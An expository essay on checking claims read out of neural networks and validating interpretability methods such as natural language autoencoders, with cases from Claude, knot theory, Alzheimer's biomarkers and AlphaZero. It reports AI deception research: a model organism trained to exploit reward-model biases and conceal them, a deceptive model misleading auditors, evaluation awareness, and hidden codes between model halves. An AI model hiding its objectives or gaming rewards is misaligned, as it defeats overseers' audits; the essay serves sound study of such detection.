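# Checking a claim read out of an AI model and testing the method that read it

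## What is read out of a model, and the two questions to ask about it

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they turn an input into an output. Developers choose a network's design, data and training procedure, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that these choices determine how the network learns, not what it learns. For each position in an input, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called its activation, which nobody can read directly. Researchers have therefore developed extraction methods, which turn a network's internals into a statement people can read. The network under study is the target model, and the statement a method produces on one occasion is a readout.

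One readout comes from the safety testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's language model. Early versions sometimes answered an English message in Russian. To find out why, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues took activations from the model as it processed such a message and fed them to a second language model they had trained to describe activations in words (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The second model repeatedly described the user as a non-native English speaker whose first language was "really" Russian. The message did contain the word "vodka", but descriptions of activations from before that word already mentioned Russian, and Claude still replied in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

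That readout contains two claims. The content claim is that the user's first language is Russian. The representation claim is that Claude Opus 4.6 represents the user as a native speaker of Russian. Asking the user would settle only the content claim, because the model could represent the user incorrectly, and the readout could misdescribe what the model represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the representation claim. They took five transcripts with switches into five different languages and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers also suspected that the switches came from training examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original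 language, and they later found such examples. This is good evidence that something related to Russian was present in the activations early on, but weaker evidence that it was a view about the user, since a network already set to write Russian could produce much the same counts.

Each claim has its own kind of check. Verification means confirming a content claim with evidence that does not depend on the extraction method. Validation means establishing that an extraction method reliably reports what the target model represents. (In software engineering, verification means checking that a product meets its specification, and validation means checking that it meets its users' needs.) Verification checks one claim at a time, and once a claim has passed, it no longer matters how it was obtained. Validation tests a method over many uses, so its result is closer to an error rate than to a verdict,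 and a method with an excellent record can still produce a bad readout.

### The four combinations

A readout is faithful if it matches what the target model represents, whether or not that is true. A readout can therefore be faithful but false, or unfaithful but true. Suppose a model has processed a letter and an extraction method yields the readout "the writer of this letter is a nurse".

| | True: the writer is a nurse | False: the writer is not a nurse |
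|---|---|---|
| Faithful: the model represents the writer as a nurse | The letter is full of ward slang and night shifts, and the model has drawn the right conclusion from them. | The slang and the shifts have misled the model. The writer is a hospital porter. |
| Unfaithful: the model represents no occupation at all | The activations hold only "hospital". The interpreter guessed "nurse", a common job there, and was lucky. | The activations hold only "hospital". The interpreter guessed "nurse", and the writer is a patient. |

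The readout is identical in all four cells. Phoning the writer would show which column applies, but not which row. A well-validated method makes the top row likely, but the column then depends on how well the target model recognises nurses.

The lucky guess is a difficult case for research because it passes every check of the content. In the porter case, the extraction method has worked and the target model has made a mistake, but the result looks like a failure of the method. This is the most useful cell in the table for anyone looking for a model's mistakes.

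Published error counts tend to combine claims that misreport the model with claims that accurately report something in the model but not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their descriptions with the text that the model had processed, and treated claims that were false of the text as confabulations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) similarly counts claims that the source text contradicts or fails to support. Strictly, a confabulation is a specific, plausible statement in a readout that nothing in the target model supports, so checking against the text is only a proxy for checking against the model. For example, one of the false descriptions said that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which it did not. That is the Korean title of the annals of the Joseon dynasty, and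 a network processing such a passage could plausibly have the title somewhere in its activations. Rereading the text cannot show whether the claim was also unfaithful to the model.

### Four ways of getting words out of a network

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property they chose beforehand from a model's activations. Its prediction is $g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $W$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $g$ turns the raw score into, say, a probability. High accuracy on new examples shows that the property can be decoded from the activations.

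A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild an activation $h$ from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. The standard version is trained to minimise $\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The vector $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active, $D$ turns that list back into an activation, and the last term penalises using many entries at once. Training doesn't label the directions, so a person or a language model writes a label for each one after looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

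Gradient attribution works backwards from an output to the input and estimates how much the output would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. This produces a map of the parts of the input that mattered for one prediction. A person then has to work out what the highlighted parts have in common.

An activation verbalizer is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Researchers insert the activation where the numbers for a word would normally enter, and the verbalizer generates text about it. Some verbalizers answer questions, but the one in the Russian case writes without being given one. It is half of a natural language autoencoder. The other half, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone.

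These methods differ in where the words come from. With a probe, the researcher supplies the word before looking. With a sparse autoencoder, someone supplies it afterwards, and with gradient attribution, whoever interprets the map supplies it. A verbalizer produces whole sentences, and as a language model it can draw on a great deal of general knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer might infer things the activation does not encode. They think probes and sparse autoencoders presumably have less room to hallucinate because they are simple operations on the activation.

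That seems right about the arithmetic but less clearly right about the labels. A label for a dictionary direction usually counts as good if it predicts when the direction will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) stresses that a label can pass this test by naming something merely correlated with what the direction does. Attribution maps have a worse problem. Barez and colleagues cite work that found some attribution methods insensitive to the network's parameters, and it is hard to see how a map that stays the same when the network changes could describe the network. The person or model that interprets the output is part of the extraction method, so a good direction with the wrong label is an unfaithful readout.

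The word "represents" also has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, a network represents whatever can be recovered from its activations. In the strong sense, the later layers also have to use it. Barez and colleagues note that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that nothing downstream uses, and a probe will pick these up. So a readout can be faithful in the weak sense and still be a poor guide to why the model did what it did.

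Training a natural language autoencoder rewards a description only if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained recover between 60 and 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld object to treating reconstruction as validation, because it only requires text that identifies the activation, and text can identify something without describing it correctly, as a nickname can. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested a related worry on a publicly released verbalizer for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the reconstruction became. It became detectably worse for only about 2 per cent of some 1,500 claims. Dingeto treats that figure as a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but the reconstruction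 score evidently depends on the gist of a description and hardly at all on its details.

Dingeto also sorts claims into four groups, in a scheme that is easy to confuse with the table above. Dingeto calls a claim "grounded" if the reconstruction depends on it, and "true" if it is true of the source text. Neither is quite the same as faithfulness to the target model. In small synthetic set-ups, Dingeto found claims that were grounded but false, because the verbalizer and the reconstructor had developed a private code that used false wording to pass information between them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own descriptions by paraphrasing them, shuffling them and translating them into French, and found little sign of any.

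### What could check a content claim

How hard a content claim is to verify depends on what it is about. Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, because anyone can reread the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement of the method, describes invented details about the input text as easy to catch. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller language model to check many such claims, and found that claims about the theme of a passage held up more often than claims about particular names or quotations.

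Claims about the outside world need evidence from the outside world. The claim about the nurse is easy to check with a phone call. Other claims require a laboratory or a wait of several years, and some may be beyond any one person's ability to judge. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, expect that much of what capable models know will be beyond an individual user, which they see as an obstacle to checking it directly.

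Claims about the target model's training or behaviour are often easier to check than they sound, at least for people inside the company that built it. The suspicion about mistranslated examples was a claim about training, and a search of the training data confirmed it. Claims about behaviour are even easier to check, because the researchers can run the model. In one case, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The descriptions at the end of that line pointed to "rabbit" as the coming rhyme, and when the researchers let the model continue, the next line ended in "rabbit".

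This verifies a claim about what the model would write. The claim that the model had planned the rhyme in advance is about its inner states, and a content claim about inner states is itself a representation claim. For example, we can't check the readout "the model suspects that this is a test" by asking a user or rereading a passage, because only what the network represents could make it true. Such a readout is true exactly when it is faithful, so only two of the table's four cells are possible, and we can't confirm the content while leaving the method's reliability for later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call a model's underlying beliefs unobservable for this reason.

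Independent evidence is still possible, but it has to come from studying the same network in another way. Šekrst and Geld use as their benchmark an experiment that Jack Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. Lindsey's team asked Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller Anthropic model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found evidence of an internal "Texas" step on the way to the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas feature and replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" label had been wrong, the answer probably would not have changed that way. One weakness is that the features came from a substitute network built to imitate the original, though the original model did produce the changed answer.

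Which group a claim belongs to can depend on how people interpret its wording. One description from a simulated blackmail scenario contained the phrase "this is a safety evaluation context". As a statement about the world, the phrase was correct, and the researchers knew this because they had set up the evaluation. But they counted it as a sign that the model was aware of the evaluation, which is a claim about an inner state. The truth of the phrase does not establish that claim, because a verbalizer might have recognised the scenario on its own.

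### Who needs which answer

Many people need only one of the two answers. A biologist who reads out of a network that short DNA fragments predict Alzheimer's disease needs to know whether they do. If it turns out that the network didn't represent this, and that the idea came from a colleague who was labelling its features, the biologist loses a reason to trust the next suggestion, but the finding about the disease is unaffected.

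An auditor, who examines a model for deception or hidden goals, has the opposite priorities from the biologist. In the Russian case, the auditor needs to know whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and it hardly matters whether the user was one. A mistaken representation is as much a finding as an accurate one. A lucky guess by the interpreter would do the biologist no harm, but it could lead the auditor to attribute to the model a suspicion it never represented.

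Kim and colleagues similarly distinguish two uses of interpretability. In one, people learn new things from a cooperative model, as when chess grandmasters learned new concepts from the program AlphaZero in work the paper cites. In the other, researchers inspect a model's internals for signs of deception. For this use, Kim and colleagues advise against relying on conversation with the model, because a deceptive model may mislead its questioner. Grandmasters can judge a new concept by whether it helps them win games. The biologist is in much the same position, because the result of a study of patients doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from.

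## Checking the claim without relying on the method

A biologist who wants to check whether short DNA fragments predict Alzheimer's disease first has to write down what length counts as short, which group of people the claim covers and how success will be measured. This has to happen before the biologist sees any results. Otherwise, someone who finds that long fragments predict the disease, or that short ones predict it only in women, can decide afterwards that this was roughly the claim.

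The biologist also writes down what would refute the claim. This is often difficult when the readout is in ordinary language. "A medical context" fits a letter from a nurse, a patient or a crime novelist, so finding out who wrote the letter could not refute it. A more specific readout, such as "the writer is a nurse", would be refuted if the writer turned out to be a porter.

The biologist then has to choose a check, and a good one shares as little as possible with the readout, including data. For example, a network trained to predict pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays might learn to associate a certain scanner with pneumonia, because the hospital uses that scanner for its sickest patients. More X-rays from the same hospital will confirm the pattern, but X-rays from another hospital probably won't.

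A check can also share the method's likely errors. A verbalizer's confabulations are plausible, so asking a second language model whether a readout sounds plausible is nearly useless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a better check when Claude Opus 4.6 answered a sum with 491, although a rigged software tool had returned 492. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and used that. The researchers then traced which internal features had influenced the answer, and found features for "ends with 91" that were active while the model was still reading the question. Tracing features examines the same network, so it isn't a fully independent check, but it is unlikely to repeat something that a verbalizer made up.

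Finally, the researchers run the check and report the result, including when the claim fails. Readers who see only the successes can't tell a method that is usually right from one that is usually wrong but used often. Bau Lab's *Week 10*, a set of course notes on interpretability, advises students to report negative results and to use at least three independent methods. Methods count as independent only if one can be wrong without the others being wrong for the same reason.

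### A proof about knots

In mathematics the check can be a proof, which is entirely independent of the method. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, and an invariant is a quantity that stays the same however you deform the loop without cutting it. Some invariants, including a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Others come from hyperbolic geometry and measure the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds.

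They trained a small neural network to predict a knot's signature from a range of geometric measurements. It was right for 78 per cent of knots it had not seen before, against 25 per cent for the baseline, so there was something to find. To see which measurements mattered, they used gradient attribution and computed a score for each measurement $x_i$:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

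Here $L$ is the network's error on one knot and $X$ is the set of knots, so $r_i$ is the average sensitivity of the error to a small change in measurement $i$. Three measurements had notably higher $r_i$ than the rest, and a new network that received only those three did as well as the original.

All three describe the surface of a thin tube around the knot. Cutting this surface open and flattening it gives a parallelogram whose sides are two complex numbers, $\mu$ for the short way round the tube and $\lambda$ for the long way. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope, $\mathrm{slope}(K) = \mathrm{Re}(\lambda/\mu)$, which measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles. A straight-line fit using only the slope also predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy.

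This led to a conjecture. Writing $\sigma(K)$ for the signature of a knot $K$ and $\mathrm{vol}(K)$ for the hyperbolic volume of the space around it, Davies and colleagues proposed that there are constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\mathrm{vol}(K) + c_2.$$

The conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it, including about 1.7 million knots from a census and about a million random ones. The researchers found counterexamples among some 36,000 further knots that they built from braids specifically to disprove it.

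*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the companion paper with the proofs, explains why volume alone cannot bound the gap between a knot's slope and twice its signature. If a loop around three strands of a knot links the knot $\ell$ times, where $\ell$ is odd, then giving those strands $q$ full twists changes the slope by about $-\ell^2 q$ and twice the signature by about $-(\ell^2-1)q$. The gap therefore grows by about $q$, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. With enough twists, the gap exceeds any bound that depends on volume alone.

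The corrected statement, which they proved, is that there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|2\sigma(K) - \mathrm{slope}(K)| \le c\,\mathrm{vol}(K)\,\mathrm{inj}(K)^{-3}.$$

The injectivity radius, $\mathrm{inj}(K)$, is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Heavy twisting creates such paths, so the theorem allows a larger gap for the knots that were counterexamples to the conjecture. For most knots the radius isn't especially small, and $c = 0.3$ would fit every example the researchers calculated.

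The millions of knots that supported the false conjecture were a weak check because they came from much the same sources as the network's training data, and heavily twisted knots are rare in those sources. The Nature paper warns that what a network learns holds only for the distribution of examples it was trained on. A much smaller set of knots, designed to refute the conjecture, showed that it was false.

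The theorem's proof does not depend on gradient attribution, so the theorem is true whether or not the method works. For the same reason, it is poor evidence for the method. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) goes through the knot project step by step and finds that machine learning contributed to only two of eleven steps. It showed that a relationship existed and that three of about twelve measurements accounted for most of it. People invented the slope, suspected that there were counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have found the relationship too, which seems likely given twelve inputs, a simple formula and nearly three million examples.

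The same Nature paper has a second result, about symmetric groups, and Davis accepts that the network contributed more to it than to the knot result. The inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 nodes, and attribution picked out a kind of edge that the mathematicians had not expected to matter. They proved that every such graph can be split in a particular way that lets a simple formula produce a certain polynomial. They also conjectured that any split of the same general kind would work, and checked this by computer on about three million cases, but did not prove it.

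### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Claims about biology can't be proved mathematically, so they have to be checked against new data. Prima Mente, a biotechnology company, trained a network called Pleiades on human DNA sequences and their methylation, a pattern of small chemical tags that helps control which genes are active. Its researchers then built a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from cell-free DNA, the fragments that circulate in the blood. They trained the classifier on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

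The Alzheimer's classifier worked well, but nobody knew what information it was using. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to find out. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the last layer of Pleiades and used gradient attribution to see which dictionary entries, or features, the classifier relied on. Nine features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragment. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on it.

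They then used ordinary statistics. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of fragments below a certain size, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. They drew 100 random resamples of the 81 people and kept the 11 candidates that were useful in at least 90 of them. With those 11, they fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and turns the total into a probability. Some of the size thresholds came from studying Pleiades, but the finished classifier runs without it.

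The 81 people can't provide an independent check on this classifier because Prima Mente trained the original classifier on them. Any quirk in their samples could have passed from the original classifier into the nine features and then into the 11 measurements. Those 11 were also chosen from 2,478 candidates, so some could easily have done well by chance. The independent test used a separate group of 25 people. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same selection process to classifiers based on methylation and on the types of cell the DNA came from.

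| Classifier | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three together | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Twenty-five people are too few to measure it precisely. If 12 of them had the disease and 13 didn't, there would be 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and each patient would appear in 13 of them. Moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by about 0.08.

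The interval for fragment length starts just above 0.5, so the classifier probably does better than guessing. The claim that fragment length generalises better than methylation is less certain, because the two intervals overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. But overlap doesn't prove that the classifiers are equally good, especially when both have scored the same people. A better test than comparing separate intervals would be to resample the 25 people many times, subtract methylation's result from fragment length's each time, and see how often the difference falls below zero.

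Even a large and clear difference might not be due to Alzheimer's. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may be predictive because it correlates with confounders, and that interpretability can't distinguish biology from artefacts of data collection. For example, if a clinic stored patients' blood for longer than healthy volunteers' blood, and storage changed the fragment lengths, a classifier could learn to detect the longer storage. As precautions, the researchers matched patients and controls by age and sex in the training group, and converted each person's measurements into ranks, which removes any change that affects all regions of the genome equally. Ranking would not remove a change that affected some regions more than others.

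The new group also helps here, since it differed in age, in how doctors made the diagnosis, and possibly in how the samples were handled. A confounder would have to be present in both groups to explain the result. Goodfire also tried its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. This suggests the classifier isn't simply detecting illness or a general decline of the nervous system, provided the Parkinson's samples were handled similarly.

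Both companies helped produce the result and benefit from it being positive, so an independent replication would be very valuable. Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept and reports that tests on larger groups are under way. The trade publication GEN reports that Prima Mente is running Pleiades in a live clinical study at 15 sites in the UK. But that study uses the full model, so good results would not show that fragment length was the reason for them or that the simple classifier works. Testing those claims requires fixing the 11 measurements and their weights in advance and applying them to a few hundred new people.

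### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

When the claim is that a model has something useful to teach, the natural check is whether people get better by learning from it. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack.

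AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along a continuation it preferred, $z_t^+$, with those along a worse one, $z_t^-$. They defined a concept as a direction $v$ in the activations that satisfies

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{at every step } t,$$

and among all such directions they chose the one with the smallest $\|v\|_1$, which favours directions that involve few neurons. A direction found in this way has no name. To turn it into something that a person could study, they searched for other positions in which the same inequalities hold and used those as puzzles.

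Most of the directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely agreed with the final version on a concept's puzzles, trained it on some of the puzzles, and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Of the remaining directions, they dropped the 27.1 per cent that could not be rebuilt more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games.

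Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to.

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
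|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. If studying made no difference, and a rise and a fall were equally likely, eight or more rises out of ten changes would happen about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is suggestive but not overwhelming. Schut and colleagues give the average gain as 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small if the 13 concepts are the sample. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3.

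A larger problem is that the study had no comparison group of grandmasters. When the researchers trained the early version of AlphaZero, they also trained copies on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and those copies improved less. No grandmaster was trained on random positions. The players may have learned the particular concepts, or that these puzzles tend to have strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for non-obvious moves habitually.

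The check also relies on AlphaZero, because the researchers marked an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. This is sensible, since AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, but a player who learned one of its mistakes would have gained a point for it. A different chess program could have evaluated the moves, or the players could have tried the ideas in games. The study is decent evidence that top players can learn to predict AlphaZero better in positions of this kind, but weaker evidence that they learned these 13 concepts.

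### A search through the training data

Claims about how a model came to behave as it does can sometimes be checked by searching its training data. Anthropic's researchers did this and found translated prompts paired with untranslated responses, which might explain why Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. These examples were in the data before anyone used the verbalizer to study the replies, so they could not be its confabulations.

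But the search confirmed the researchers' guess about the training data, whereas the readout had only described the user. A person had to think of why a model might so readily infer that English messages came from foreign speakers. People also had to interpret the results in the other cases. Attribution picked out three measurements, and mathematicians came up with the slope. A list of nine features became a theory about fragment length only after people looked at what those features tracked. So when a check succeeds, some of the credit belongs to whoever turned the readout into a claim.

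Finding the examples also doesn't show that they caused the switching. A large training set contains many kinds of mistake, so someone who searches for one kind has a fair chance of finding a few instances. It would help to count the examples and to check whether the untranslated responses were in the languages the model switched into. The most direct test would be to remove the examples, retrain the model and see whether it still answers in Russian.

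In another case from the same audit, Claude Opus 4.6 kept giving an answer such as 48 even though its own written calculations came to 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected, before they used the verbalizer, that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers attached. Confirming such an idea would be even weaker evidence about the verbalizer, since the idea didn't come from it.

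### Whether checking the claims is enough

One could argue that extraction methods don't need validating, because they only have to generate hypotheses that independent checks can then test. Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", meaning that interpretability helped it decide which of many possible signals to test first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest a similar workflow, in which the verbalizer generates ideas quickly and slower methods test them. Davis is unimpressed by the claims made for deep learning in mathematics, but agrees that mathematicians can use it to identify which conjectures deserve study.

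The argument for this view is good. Once a conjecture is proved, it doesn't matter where the mathematician got it. A bad suggestion wastes only the time it takes to test, so a method can be wrong most of the time and still be valuable. Suppose one candidate biomarker in a hundred is real. A biologist who picks candidates at random will run about a hundred studies for each discovery, while one who uses a method that is right one time in ten will run about ten. The second biologist needs fewer studies whether or not the method's readouts are faithful. Validating the method is difficult, because researchers rarely know what an activation encodes, and a method that passed its tests on one network may fail on the next.

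For the biologist and the mathematician, this seems basically right. They still need a rough idea of how often a method's suggestions turn out to be correct, at least to decide whether the method is worth using. The four cases above can't provide one, because they were published as successes. Estimating a success rate would require a list of every readout that researchers took seriously enough to test, including the ones that didn't lead to anything.

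Checking is also slow. Testing 13 chess concepts took considerable time from four world champions, and the fragment-length result still needs larger studies. A verbalizer can produce hundreds of words for every word the target model reads or writes, and each description contains several claims. People can test only a tiny fraction of these claims, and they will tend to choose the ones that already looked interesting or easy to test.

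Each check also covers only one claim. The proof of the knot theorem gives a mathematician no particular reason to believe the next attribution map, especially if Davis is right that a simpler tool would have found the same thing. Confirmed claims build a track record, but only for the kinds of claims people can confirm. A verbalizer might be good at describing the topic of a text, which anyone can check, and bad at describing what the model intends to do about it. Its record on topics would then make its descriptions of intentions seem more reliable than they are.

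Checking what a method reports can't reveal what it missed. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in its activations, and acknowledge that it may have others. Davies and colleagues point out that when a network fails to predict one quantity from another, the two may still be related in a way too complicated for that network to learn. A biologist looking for leads loses something when a method misses a biomarker, but the biomarkers it does find are just as useful.

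Checking a readout is much harder for an auditor. The most important readout in an audit may be that there is no sign of deception, which contains no individual claims to check. The auditor also cannot look up what the model believes or intends, and waiting to see how it behaves after release could allow the harm that the audit was supposed to prevent. The auditor needs to know how often the method misses deception, and the only way to measure that is to test the method on models whose deception somebody already knows about.

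## Testing the method on cases with known answers

Researchers usually create cases with known answers by training a model to have a particular property, such as a secret word or a hidden goal. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists breed for experiments.

A fair test needs one team to plant a fact in a model and another to try to extract it. Putting the fact in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model learns it, so the first team has to check that it did. Otherwise, a failed planting would look like a failure of the extraction method. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes the same point about attribution methods. It counts part of an input as important only if removing that part changes the network's prediction, whatever role the part had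 in producing the data.

The second team receives the model but isn't told the planted fact. Before it looks at anything, it decides which activations to read, what to ask and which readouts will count as a discovery. Some of the models it receives should contain no planted fact, and the team shouldn't know which ones or how many.

The teams then count two kinds of error separately. The miss rate is the share of planted facts that the method failed to report. The false-alarm rate is the share of models with no planted fact in which the method reported one. A useless method can still have high overall accuracy. If 90 models out of 100 contain a planted fact, a method that reports one every time is right 90 per cent of the time.

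### How a natural language autoencoder learns

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both halves of a natural language autoencoder as copies of the target model. One half, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$, rescaled to a suitable length, and writes a description $z$. The other half, the reconstructor, is cut off at the layer that $h$ came from and turns $z$ into an estimate of the activation, $AR(z)$.

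Untrained copies don't work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with ordinary supervised training. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

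After that the summaries are no longer needed. The verbalizer writes descriptions of new activations, the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation, and reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors. The reconstructor goes on learning at the same time. Both are reducing the reconstruction loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\right],$$

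which is the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar h\|^2\right]},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that guessed the average every time would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The summaries alone give a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning roughly doubles it.

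The description affects the loss only through $AR(z)$, so it can lower the loss without being true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the fraction of variance explained kept rising. Starting from summaries, with a penalty for drifting too far from them, keeps the descriptions readable. But the summaries are another model's guesses about what a network would represent, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

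True information can go unrewarded even when the reconstructor is perfect. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proves this for activations and estimates of length 1. The smallest achievable loss for a description $z$ is then $2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|$, where $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "north or south" rules out half the possibilities, but north and south average to zero, as do all four directions together, so the smallest achievable loss is 2 with or without the description.

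### Checking descriptions against known text

The easiest known answer to obtain is the text that the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbalizer's claims about themes were more often right than its claims about details. They also ran it on the last ten tokens (words or parts of words) of each text, and found that a claim made at the final token was more likely to be true if it had also appeared at earlier ones. This is a useful rule of thumb, but repetition isn't independent confirmation. Neighbouring activations have a lot in common and the same verbalizer describes them all, so it could repeat a habitual mistake.

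They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual claims were so noisy that the researchers consider reconstruction only a weak check on any single claim. That fits Dingeto's finding that changing one claim rarely makes a detectable difference.

In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with longer training, even though true claims help reconstruction more. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* reports a worse result from retraining autoencoders on three open models. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects rose with the fraction of variance explained, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. In four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open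 models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76 and 93 per cent of claims. The two studies used different target models, and this count is stricter because it includes claims that the text merely fails to support.

Yet a language model that saw only these descriptions could identify properties of the text, such as its topic or sentiment, with 79 to 86 per cent accuracy. For example, one text gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind a stage name. The description conveyed that the passage was about somebody's real name, but it included three wrong names, one of which was Kristopher Ellis.

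Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding accuracy directly. They had Claude Opus 4.8 score each description against the text and several likely continuations, and added that score to the reward. Doing this throughout training reduced the verbalizer's false claims mainly by making its descriptions vague. Doing it only for a short final phase improved accuracy substantially and made the descriptions only slightly vaguer.

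But the judge's instructions give no credit and no penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because the judge can't check them. A verbalizer could therefore become much more accurate about the text without becoming more accurate about the model.

A comparison with another method can sometimes show what a description left out. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test by Chalnev, who developed a similar system independently. The descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations, so the activations contained information that the descriptions had lost.

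### An audit with a planted objective

For a test closer to a real audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective, following a design that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025. The objective concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers first trained Haiku on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it did so.

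The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it didn't know about the earlier paper. To succeed, the agent had to establish that Haiku knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models, not just notice chocolate in odd places.

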